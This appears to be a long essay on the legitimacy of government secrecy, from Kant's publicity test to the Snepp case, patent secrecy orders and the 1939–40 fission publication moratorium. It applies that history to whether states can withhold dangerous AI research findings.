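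It is also unclear why a self-defeating principle should be unjust. Kant used his test to condemn rebellion even against a tyrant, arguing that openly declaring a right to rebel would make it impossible to found a state. But a ruler with irresistible power could safely announce that he would execute rebels, so by this reasoning more of a despot's policies pass the test as his power grows.

The legal philosopher David Luban suggested looking at why publication would defeat the policy. That defeat counts against the policy only if the people who would obstruct it have, at least in part, morally good reasons. Small states have such reasons for resisting annexation, unlike gangsters avoiding arrest. The raid's need for secrecy therefore doesn't count against it, but the official needs some other way to tell good reasons from bad ones, so Kant's test isn't enough on its own.

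Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, rejected the link between publicity and justice altogether. He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that secrecy can make right an action that would be wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. An occasional justified lie does little damage while most people disapprove of lying, but if everyone knew that such lies were permitted, the disapproval would fade. If a government followed his view, citizens would have to rely on an enlightened few whom they couldn't identify. Kant's test has a milder form of the same defect, because an official can apply it in her head and citizens will never know whether she did.

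### Publishing the rule and keeping the secret

Thompson, at first with the political philosopher Amy Gutmann, called for actual publicity. Under what he called second-order publicity, officials admit that they are keeping something secret, justify the secrecy in terms of general policy, and disclose the procedure for adopting and running secret policies. They withhold only the details. Citizens can then debate in advance whether this kind of information should be secret, and can review the details afterwards. In Sagar's example, a government that wanted secret prisons would have to win approval for having them but would not have to say where they were. American classification partly follows this pattern, since the presidential order on what officials may classify is public.

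The proposal assumes that citizens can authorise a policy, and hold someone accountable for it, if they know what kind of policy it is and why it is secret. Thompson himself saw a weakness in this, because people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. Someone might approve of secret prisons in wartime but be appalled by what the guards did in one of them. She could object once the files open, but by then it would be too late to protect the prisoners.

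Sagar raises the harder problem that giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it. Intelligence agencies have what he calls black secrets, whose existence they will neither confirm nor deny because either answer would help an adversary. Only the executive has the information to estimate how much harm an explanation would do, so the officials whom Thompson wanted to restrain decide how far the restraint applies to them. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Officials under pressure may also give reasons too general to be useful.

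His evidence was the budget of the American intelligence agencies. The Constitution requires a public account of government spending, yet for half a century officials resisted publishing even the agencies' total. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had risen, and that the details would soon come out. In 2005 a federal judge held that a plaintiff's belief that disclosure was harmless was "of no moment", because the law left that judgement to the director.

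In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required the director of national intelligence to publish the total intelligence budget. The director reported $43.5 billion, and the government has published a total every year since while keeping the breakdown classified. This supports Sagar's suspicion that officials exaggerate the harm openness would do. It also suggests that Thompson's proposal can work when a legislature specifies what officials must publish.

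### Commands that bind whatever their content

Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, argues that citizens can authorise policies they know nothing about, so one of the two problems Thompson set out to solve doesn't exist. Thompson believed that they cannot, and that secret policies therefore need some publicity to make up for the missing knowledge. Mokrosinska relies on an old account of authority, found in Thomas Hobbes, H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, in which a command binds people because someone entitled to give it has given it, whatever its merits. Philosophers call such authority content-independent. Democracies seem to need it, since citizens disagree about justice but have to live under one set of rules, so that a person who voted against a tax, for example, still owes it.

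Her original contribution is to argue that if a policy's binding force doesn't come from its content, it doesn't come from citizens' knowledge of that content either. On this view, citizens authorise a procedure for making policies and a set of limits on it. They need to know that a policy came out of this procedure, which she calls its pedigree, but not what the policy says. They have therefore authorised a secret policy in the same way as any other policy they haven't examined.

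The philosopher Christopher Kutz had argued that secrecy undermines a state's right to rule, because people who don't know what their state is doing can neither agree nor disagree with it. He also made a practical objection, which goes back to Raz, that a command can't guide people who haven't heard it. Mokrosinska answers that many policies aren't meant to guide the public. Instructions on gathering intelligence abroad, for example, only need to reach the intelligence officers.

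The argument depends heavily on the limits it sets on a policy's authority. Mokrosinska holds that a policy loses its authority if it violates values such as equality, or if officials made it by an unfair procedure. But whether a secret policy stays within those limits depends on its content. A citizen who hears only that a surveillance programme was properly approved can't tell whether it targets foreign spies or the opposition party.

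Mokrosinska accepts that someone must be able to inspect secret policies. Officials can't avoid scrutiny by calling their conduct private, just as a stockbroker who ruins a client can't call her trades a private matter. If the public can't see the policy now, legislators or judges can examine it in private, and the public can examine it once the danger has passed. She agrees that Thompson's second-order publicity helps with this, though she considers it unnecessary for authority. So her argument establishes, at most, that citizens needn't inspect a secret policy themselves before it can bind them, though someone must still be able to inspect it on their behalf.

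### Deep and shallow secrets

People can ask to inspect a policy only if they suspect it exists. In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow and deep secrets in private dealings. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what anyone said, that is a shallow secret. If she has no idea there was a meeting, it is a deep secret. She can respond to a shallow secret by asking about it or looking for another job, but she can do nothing to protect herself against a deep one.

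*Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), distinguishes shallow government secrets from deep ones. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency suspects that they exist. Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Their depth depends on how many people know of them, what sorts of people, how much they know and how soon they find out. A secret that a few like-minded officials share is deeper than one that the opposition's leaders also know. Pozen argues that governments can often justify shallow secrets but find it much harder to justify deep ones, which tend to have perverse consequences and to worsen the harms of ordinary secrecy.

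Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrets, those whose existence citizens know about, for two reasons. First, when a state marks a file as classified, citizens can recognise this as an instruction to leave the file alone, but a state that hides the file's existence gives them no instruction. Second, citizens can't demand an account of something they have never thought of. She applies this restriction even to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld had defended its secrecy by arguing that a democracy's most basic task is to survive. Mokrosinska replies that a good end doesn't make undemocratic means democratic, just as breaking into a car remains a wrong even when done to get an accident victim to hospital.

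Her distinction between deep and shallow secrets is less sharp than it looks. She gives military research programmes as an example of a shallow secret, since people know that the state runs them. Americans knew this in 1943 too, but they didn't know that one such programme was building an atomic bomb. A secret can therefore look deep or shallow depending on how narrowly one describes it, and Kant's maxims have the same problem. Pozen's scale fits the Manhattan Project better because it takes into account that a great many people worked on it, that most of them knew very little, and that the public learned of it only in August 1945.

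A shallow secret isn't always acceptable either. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. The abuse in the photographs is still illegal even when people know that the photographs exist.

Pozen wants officials to disclose secret activities in general terms and let other branches and agencies oversee them. *what is deep secrecy* (2010), a post by the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records, describes his conclusion as troubling for advocates of freedom of information because he leaves so much room between full exposure and full concealment. *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article about law that officials keep from the public, proposes, among other reforms, a stricter principle that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law.

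### Pleading necessity

Officials who keep secrets that no public rule allows often say they had no choice. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this claim. One is that the state's survival depended on secrecy, as Poland's government argued when it would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. The other is that government couldn't function without secrecy, as British ministers argued when they refused to release the March 2003 Cabinet minutes on the invasion of Iraq.

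She argues that necessity can't give officials authority, because authority has limits that people can state in advance, and nobody can predict what necessity will require. The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet imagined a government that lists the emergencies in which it may suspend the law. When an emergency comes that isn't on the list, the government can say that this one is pressing enough to override the list, so a rule that allows whatever is necessary doesn't limit the government at all.

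Both of her main examples of this drift are recent. France gave its police emergency powers after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the government used them to ban protests at a climate summit and put activists under house arrest. In Britain, ministers withheld the Iraq minutes under a veto meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, objected that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional.

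Mokrosinska doesn't conclude that officials must let a catastrophe happen. She borrows the idea of vindication from the political theorist David Owen. An official who breaks a fundamental principle still acts wrongly, but the act is vindicated if the community later finds that, all things considered, it doesn't regret what the official did. Unlike authority, which officials must have before they act, vindication can come only afterwards, and it doesn't permit them to do the same again.

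A critic might object that officials must use some rule to recognise exceptional cases, and that a legislature could write that rule down. Mokrosinska answers, following the philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, that a case covered by a rule would not be exceptional, and that officials would need a further rule to decide when the first one applied. This is right about cases nobody could foresee, but not about most secrecy, which is as routine and predictable as an army's need to hide its positions. Mokrosinska can accept this, because in routine cases the authority comes from the legislature's decision, and necessity only explains why the legislature made it. Her argument matters most when officials keep a secret that no public rule allowed. Even then, citizens can vindicate the officials only if the secret eventually comes out.

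### Sagar's problem of the overseer

Mokrosinska's defence depends on legislators or judges who can examine secrets on the public's behalf. Sagar calls this mediation and sees two difficulties with it. The overseers have to trust the officials they are checking, because the executive runs the security agencies day to day and largely controls what anyone else sees. They also have to work in secret, since a detailed public report would reveal what is being protected. Citizens therefore can't tell whether the overseers are diligent, partisan or too friendly with the agencies, and have to trust them as well as the officials.

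Mokrosinska's 2018 article collects several possible ways to improve oversight. A committee can include members of the opposition, who have a motive to look closely. In Germany, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. If opposition members pursue their own agenda, a legislature could use a panel of independent experts. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser recommends several stages of review, so that overseers at each stage know that others may examine their work. She would also give committees more power to demand documents, and adjust their size and structure so that the executive has less reason to fear leaks, or less excuse to claim that it does.

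These measures would probably help with shallow secrets. They do less for deep ones, because a committee can't demand a document that it doesn't know about. Adding stages of review also doesn't let the public see what happens in any of them. Sagar concludes that democracies in practice rely on unauthorised leaks. This worries him because it makes democratic oversight depend on the personal virtues of the people involved.

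### One training method under two rules

Suppose that scientists at a government laboratory find a cheap way to train an ordinary AI model to shut down power stations, and the government decides to withhold the method. In the first version, the legislature has passed a statute that allows an agency to withhold any method that would let a small group cause mass deaths. A panel reviews each decision, and the agency publishes the number of methods it is withholding each year and must release each one when good defences exist. In the second version, the head of government has signed a directive that gives the agency the same power, with review by the same panel. Only the agency, the laboratory, the panel and a few senior legislators know about the directive, and the agency publishes nothing.

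Kant's test separates the two versions less sharply than one might expect, because it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. The principle of withholding methods that would help mass killers could survive publication in either version. But the officials acting under the directive also follow a second principle, which is to hide the rule, and Luban asks why they need to. The resistance they expect counts against them if they fear that researchers would rightly call the rule too broad, but not if they fear that terrorists would start looking for such methods, because that resistance is not morally justified.

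The statute meets Thompson's requirement, although his worry about general policies still applies. Voters who approve of hiding methods for mass killing can't see whether the agency has stretched the category to cover a method its spies find useful. The yearly number gives them a little evidence, since a jump from three methods to three hundred would prompt questions. The directive fails his requirement even if the officials have excellent reasons for it, because the public has no opportunity to consider those reasons.

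For Mokrosinska, a decision under the statute can bind people who never learn what the method is, as long as the agency respects the limits and somebody can check that it does. A university researcher who discovers the method independently can read the statute and see that she should ask before publishing. The directive gives her no instruction, so she can neither obey nor defy it. The laboratory's staff know what the directive requires of them, but on Mokrosinska's view it still lacks democratic authority, because citizens can't call anyone to account for it.

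The officials with the directive need to plead necessity, while those with the statute don't, because the legislature foresaw their case. If the officials with the directive open the file ten years later, it might show that nobody else found the method in that time, and that announcing the rule would have led others to look for it. The public could then be glad of what the officials did. That approval would vindicate them, but it would not mean that the public had authorised them. The file might instead show that three foreign laboratories published the method within a year. In that case the directive soon stopped protecting anyone, and it kept power companies from preparing for an attack that others already knew how to carry out.

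Sagar's problem arises under both rules, because the panel learns how dangerous the method is from the laboratory that found it and the agency that wants to hide it. The panel could ask independent experts to repeat the tests, but they too would have to work in secret. Under the statute, outsiders at least know the panel exists and can press the legislature to give it its own technical staff. Under the directive, only the panel and the few legislators can press for that staff, and they can't tell anyone if the agency refuses.

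On Pozen's scale, the statute keeps the method a fairly shallow secret, while the directive makes it a deep one, though it would be deeper if no legislators knew. The government could make the secret shallower without revealing the method, for example by informing the opposition's leaders or publishing the directive after two years. It could also announce that a rule exists but withhold the text, roughly as the White House had done with its framework for AI models as of October 2026. Citizens could then ask to see the rule, but they could not tell whether officials were following it until they had read it.

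## Whom can the state silence without their agreement?

In the United States, most people who must keep government secrets agreed in writing to do so, as a condition of seeing classified information. About 4.2 million people held or were eligible for a security clearance in 2019. The government has far less power over a researcher who discovers something dangerous with private money and has signed no such agreement. Two statutes, one on nuclear weapons and the other on patent applications, let officials silence her without her agreement. Officials rarely use either against private people, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment allows them to.

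### Frank Snepp and the book without secrets

When Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968, he had to promise not to reveal classified information. He also had to promise not to publish anything about the agency, or about intelligence work in general, without its specific approval, even after he left. This requirement to submit writing to an official body before publishing it is called prepublication review. Snepp reaffirmed his obligations in another agreement when he resigned in 1976. He then wrote *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the agency's activities in South Vietnam, let officials believe that he would submit it, and published it without doing so.

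The government sued Snepp for breaking the agreement. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that his book contained no classified material. Because of that concession, the trial judge stopped Snepp's lawyers from asking whether the agency considered anything in the book secret. The judge ordered Snepp to submit his future writing for review and awarded his profits to the government. An appeals court agreed that he had broken a valid contract, but it thought he had a constitutional right to publish unclassified information. It would have allowed the government only token damages, plus punitive damages if a jury found he had deceived the agency.

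The Supreme Court gave the government the profits after all. It imposed a constructive trust, which treats money made by betraying someone's trust as belonging to the person betrayed. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances. Six justices held that he had betrayed the agency's trust whether or not the book contained secrets, because he had promised to let the agency check. A former agent relying on his own judgement might expose a source without realising it. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, had testified that because of Snepp's book and others like it, some sources had stopped working with the agency and foreign intelligence services had complained.

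The majority also had a practical reason for letting the government take Snepp's profits. The government only had to show that he had skipped the review, whereas proving to a jury that he deserved punishment might have forced the agency to reveal more secrets in court.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He pointed out that neither Congress nor the contract had provided for this remedy. If Snepp had submitted the book, the agency would have had to clear it unchanged, so breaking his promise had earned him nothing. Stevens compared the promise to an employee's agreement not to work for a competitor. Courts enforce such an agreement only if the employer needs it to protect a legitimate interest that the public interest doesn't outweigh, and only for as long as necessary. Snepp's promise had no end date. Stevens also feared that reviewers would delay critical books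 or press authors to soften them.

He also objected that the majority had decided the case without full briefing or argument, on a petition that the government had filed only as a fallback. The government had told the Court that punitive damages would be enough to protect the agency. The majority rejected the comparison with private employers. It held that the law on their agreements had no bearing on a contract the CIA's director made to protect intelligence sources, so a promise of silence to the state can be more binding than the same promise to a company.

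In a footnote, the majority suggested that even without an express agreement from Snepp, the CIA could have protected the government's interests by "imposing reasonable restrictions on employee activities". This was an aside, since Snepp had signed an agreement, and the cases the footnote cited were about matters such as civil servants' political campaigning. Stevens noted that none of them had required employees to submit their public statements for approval. If the footnote is right, the government's power over its staff comes mainly from the job and the access it gives them, and the signature mostly makes that power easier to enforce. The footnote does not extend that power to people who never worked for the government.

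### The form that cleared staff sign today

People with access to classified information now sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement. It covers classified information, marked or unmarked, and some information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. The duty lasts for life unless an authorised official releases the signer in writing. A signer who isn't sure whether something is classified must ask before disclosing it. Since 1988, Congress has required such agreements to state that whistleblower laws override them.

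The form also requires signers to hand over any royalties they earn by disclosing classified information without permission. This clause is narrower than the remedy the Supreme Court imposed on Snepp, who had to give up his book earnings even though the government conceded that the book disclosed nothing classified.

Standard Form 312 doesn't impose general prepublication review, but a separate form does for people with access to sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. They must submit any writing, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain such information, and the agency promises an answer within 30 working days. Five former intelligence and military employees challenged the review system in 2019, complaining of vague standards and long delays. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, relying on Snepp, and the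 Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022.

AI companies may increasingly ask their own staff to sign these forms. In June 2026, the White House ordered a classified testing process in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). An engineer who wants to know how the agency tests her company's model would probably need a security clearance. She would then owe the government lifelong silence about what she learned, even though the company pays her salary.

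The form she signs wouldn't cover what she already knew from the company's own tests. But once she has read the classified results, she may find it hard to write about the model's hacking skills without drawing on those results, and under the form she is supposed to ask if she is unsure. So a company that wants someone free to warn the public might do well to leave some of its safety staff without clearances.

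### What officials may classify

The rules on classification come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. Its preamble says that the American people must be informed of their government's activities and that the country's progress depends on the free flow of information, but also that national defence requires some secrets. The order appears to be still in force in late 2026, though a president could amend or replace it without Congress because it is not a statute.

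The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall under one of eight subjects, which include scientific matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified.

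Whether officials can classify private AI research depends mostly on who owns or controls it. Suppose a company pays for its own study and discovers how to make a model attack water treatment plants. The finding fits the subjects on the list, and an official could easily describe the damage. But the official has no power under the order to classify it, because the company did the work for itself. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 classification order explicitly barred officials from classifying private research that revealed no classified information the researcher had received, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Obama's order has much the same effect because of how it defines the information it covers.

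The state has more power to keep a company's study secret if the Defense Department pays for it, because the company is then working for the government. Several leading AI companies have defence contracts, and a contract can specify in advance which results will be classified. If the NSA tests a company's model and finds a weakness that the company has also found, the agency can classify its own report. The company could still publish its own finding, as long as nobody there had drawn on the agency's report.

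The rule is less clear if the company voluntarily gives its results to the government. The government controls its own copy and what its experts write about it. But the order defines control in terms of the agency that originated the information, which suggests that handing over a report doesn't give officials power over the original. An agency might argue otherwise if it had helped design the tests or paid for part of the computing. No published court decision appears to settle how much government involvement would be enough to give it control.

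The order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This would protect a government-funded mathematical result about why neural networks learn. It would give little protection to a government-funded study of how to break into power stations, which is applied research and related to national security. The hard cases are in between, such as a general training method that makes a model better at everything, including hacking.

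The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Because the ban concerns motives, an official may not classify a test report to hide the fact that a government laboratory broke its own safety rules, but he may classify the same report if he believes it would help an attacker. Cleared staff may challenge the decision within the government. Outsiders can request the report under freedom of information law, but a judge can't be sure of the official's motive and will usually give his explanation considerable weight.

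### Nuclear data and *The Progressive*

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts certain nuclear information no matter who owns it. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. It includes all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government removes it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has no connection to the government.

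The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that the data will be used that way. The government can also ask a judge to block a disclosure before it happens. Officials have seldom applied the category to private work. The best-known example dates from 2001, when the Department of Energy applied it to parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately.

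In 1979 the government tried to use the Act against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. When the magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, officials replied that it contained Restricted Data.

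Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, banned publication in March while the case continued. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a country develop one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would damage a precious freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which freedom of the press would be worthless. The editors declined security clearances, so they couldn't read parts of the case against them.

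The ban didn't last long. A researcher helping the magazine found a weapons report on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then described similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A small Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

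An appeals court had heard arguments a few days earlier but never ruled, so nobody knows whether the ban would have survived. The lawsuit also spread the secret, because by going to court the government indicated to every other country that Morland's informed guess was at least partly right. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

Some AI results would fall under the Act. Suppose a company trains a model on public text, and a tester gets it to write a correct account of how the parts of a hydrogen bomb fit together. That account is data concerning the design of a nuclear weapon, even though a model wrote it. But the company can't tell whether the account is correct without comparing it with secrets it isn't allowed to see, which is one reason to bring in government experts. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had been working with the National Nuclear Security Administration,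 the federal agency that maintains American warheads, to assess its models for nuclear risks.

The model itself is harder to classify. No physicist could read the design in its weights, but someone with the file might be able to extract it. It is unclear whether the file counts as data concerning weapons design, and whether publishing it would be a crime if the company didn't know what it contained. The Act almost certainly doesn't cover a warning without technical detail that models have become useful to bomb designers. It also doesn't cover hacking, pathogens or the other dangers AI companies test for, because Congress wrote it only for nuclear technology.

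### Secrecy orders on private inventors

Patent secrecy orders cover a wide range of subjects, but only inventions for which someone files a patent application. They began during the First World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended them to peacetime. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for another specialist to build it, so publishing one makes those instructions available to everyone.

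The Patent Office screens applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to the defence agencies. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that the most recent readable list dates from 1971. It included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. People who requested later versions received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. This falls short of Thompson's second-order publicity, because Congress published the power and its procedure but the agencies conceal which kinds of invention they apply it to.

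Most secrecy orders cover work the government paid for, so the government is, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) puts it, silencing itself. The rest, known as "John Doe" orders, fall on private inventors. The patent office imposed 49 of them in the 2016 fiscal year. In 2018, when 43 of the 85 new orders fell on private inventors, the Federation of American Scientists (2018) called such orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. Its *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the official figures since 2020.

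| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, with 168 new orders, and the Air Force, with 113. For 2025, a patent attorney's video, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors. Over the five years in the table, private inventors received about 15 new orders a year. The United States gets roughly half a million patent applications a year, so that is about one order per 33,000 applications.

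A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types of order, which vary in strictness. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the inventor make some use of her idea within the country and file for patents in certain other countries. Another applies the usual rules for classified information. The strictest bars disclosure to anyone who didn't already know of the invention, though officials can attach a permit that relaxes it.

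An inventor's claim to compensation also covers any government use of the invention. Once the patent office has found the application allowable, she can ask the agency for payment while the order is still in force, and sue if it refuses. Otherwise she has to wait until the office lifts the order and grants the patent. Nestor cites a House committee's 1980 conclusion that this right was "more illusory than real". To win, the inventor must prove what she lost, which is hard when she couldn't show the invention to customers. A court can hear the case behind closed doors, but the government may still argue that some evidence is too secret to use.

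An AI method might be out of date before a compensation claim is resolved. Compensation also doesn't help a researcher who wants to warn the public about a danger and never hoped to sell anything, and none of it goes to the people who might have needed the warning.

Inventors have rarely managed to test these orders against the right to free speech. Nestor found essentially one case in which anyone properly raised the argument, *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015). After the government lifted the order on their method of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, the inventors sued for compensation and asked the court to declare that the order had violated their free speech. The Air Force replied that the free speech claim was moot because they were now free to speak, and the court agreed. They would have had to bring that claim while the order was in force,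 probably in a closed courtroom.

An inventor can't make the agencies impose an order either. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), a man who believed he had found a fast and cheap way to enrich uranium asked for a secrecy order on his own application. The Defense and Energy Departments refused. When he sued, the judge ruled that the danger of someone misusing his application was too remote to give him a right to sue. The case suggests that the agencies don't suppress everything an applicant presents as dangerous, but it shows little about how they choose.

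A privately funded AI method could receive a secrecy order if the company tried to patent it, though nobody outside the government can say whether AI methods are on the current list. A company can avoid the process by keeping the method as a trade secret, as many do with their best training techniques. It can also publish before it files. American patent law generally gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, and agencies are unlikely to impose secrecy on what everyone can already read. The NSA's director made the same point to Congress after his agency's brief secrecy order against the computer scientist George Davida in 1978. The Act therefore mainly restrains inventors who file before publishing.

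An order on the technique for attacking water plants might also prevent the researcher from giving her warning, because the usual wording covers "material information" about the application. A careful lawyer might advise her not even to announce that models can now attack water systems, although she could argue that this warning describes a public danger rather than the invention.

### When no special statute applies

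Many dangerous AI findings fall outside all of these powers. Suppose a researcher has no clearance or government contract, nobody has applied for a patent, and her finding has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If she is about to post it online, her employer may be able to sue her under her contract, but the government, with no statute written for the purpose, would have to persuade a judge to forbid publication.

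The Supreme Court made it difficult for the government to ban publication in advance in 1971, when it refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court held that the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. Nestor asks how a court could then uphold a ban on information that a private person created, given that the Pentagon Papers belonged to the government and were already marked secret. A good answer for some AI findings is that people could use them to cause physical harm, such as poisoning a city, which nobody could do with a political history. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted to let the newspapers publish, would have allowed a ban if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A working attack on water plants might meet his test, at least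 until the operators had repaired the flaw, but a warning that such attacks are possible almost certainly wouldn't.

The Espionage Act can punish people for disclosing national defence information even if they never signed a secrecy agreement. But in 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on American aviation from public sources and sent them to Germany. The court reasoned that the government hadn't kept the information secret. On this reading the Act protects secrets that the government holds, so it normally wouldn't cover a private finding that the government never possessed. Heine's sources were public, though, and a court might treat an unpublished method for disabling the power grid differently.

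Export controls give the state more power over private companies. The Commerce Department can forbid a company to share controlled technology with foreign nationals without a licence, even if they work in the company's own offices. But its rules generally exempt technology that the owner has openly published. A company could therefore be barred from showing a method to one foreign colleague but free to publish it, unless another rule applied.

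The White House's June 2026 order on AI doesn't fill these gaps, because it leaves review voluntary. Congress could write an AI version of Restricted Data, making certain methods secret no matter who discovers them. It would have to define those methods far more narrowly than "all data concerning" AI, because a definition that broad would make ordinary homework illegal. Even a narrow definition would raise the constitutional question that the appeals court never answered in the case of *The Progressive*.

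## What happens when the state asks instead of ordering?

Officials who have no power to order silence can still ask for it. A request needs the recipient's consent, which a secrecy statute does not. But a request leaves no order for a judge to examine, and people who might object may never hear of it. Nuclear physicists received such requests in 1939 and 1940, academic cryptographers between 1977 and 1981, and AI companies, by most accounts, in late 2026. The 1939 request came from a fellow physicist, because governments had hardly begun to take an interest in the research.

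### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was working in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, those might split more atoms and so power a bomb. He thought a bomb would be dangerous in general and especially in the hands of certain governments. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong French team, to raise the idea of withholding results on this kind of reaction, but Joliot did not reply.

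In March, Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn found the extra neutrons at Columbia, and so did Enrico Fermi's team there. Fermi disliked secrecy in science and wanted to publish. Szilard later recalled that he and Edward Teller argued with Fermi at length, and that Fermi finally said this was a democracy and, since the other two opposed publishing, he would go along with the majority.

Joliot's team had meanwhile reported the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to put the date of each discovery on record, but that the journals delay printing them. British physicists were ready to cooperate. Joliot's team answered in April that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. Historians also cite Joliot's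 wish to be first and his belief in open exchange between countries as reasons.

On 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium. They might have written anyway, since Hahn's discovery was public. The Americans gave up and published too. Joliot's refusal alone had ended the scheme, and nobody could have punished him for it.

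A second attempt, made after the war had begun, did better. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of a new element made from uranium, and the British protested that the paper might help Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already pressing for a system of review at the National Research Council, a private body that advises the government. The council set up a committee on scientific publications, and Breit ran the part that dealt with uranium. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. He passed each one to a few specialists, and if they thought it might help a weapons programme, he asked the author to wait. The journal recorded the date it received the paper, so the author kept the credit. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on a possible new nuclear fuel that he had submitted in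 May 1940, and the *Physical Review* printed it in 1946.

Neither Breit nor the editors had any legal power over authors, who could have sent their papers to a newspaper. Hardly anyone seems to have refused. The arrangement protected careers, the reviewers were respected colleagues, and the fall of France had removed the most important laboratory outside the agreement. But an author who thought the reviewers were wrong could only argue with them, and some of them also advised the government's uranium project. The public and Congress had no part in the arrangement. When the Army took over the work in 1942, physicists who joined had to accept its security rules, so state secrecy replaced the voluntary silence after about two years.

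It is hard to say how much the silence achieved. Fermi agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from his own graphite, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Bothe might have caught his error if he had seen Fermi's measurement, though some historians think the German army rejected graphite mainly because purifying it would have cost too much. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that British and American journals had stopped printing anything about fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

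### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography at home. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a new way for strangers to communicate secretly. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that members who presented work on cryptography at international meetings without an export licence might be breaking the law on arms exports. He wrote from his home address and did not mention that he worked for the NSA.

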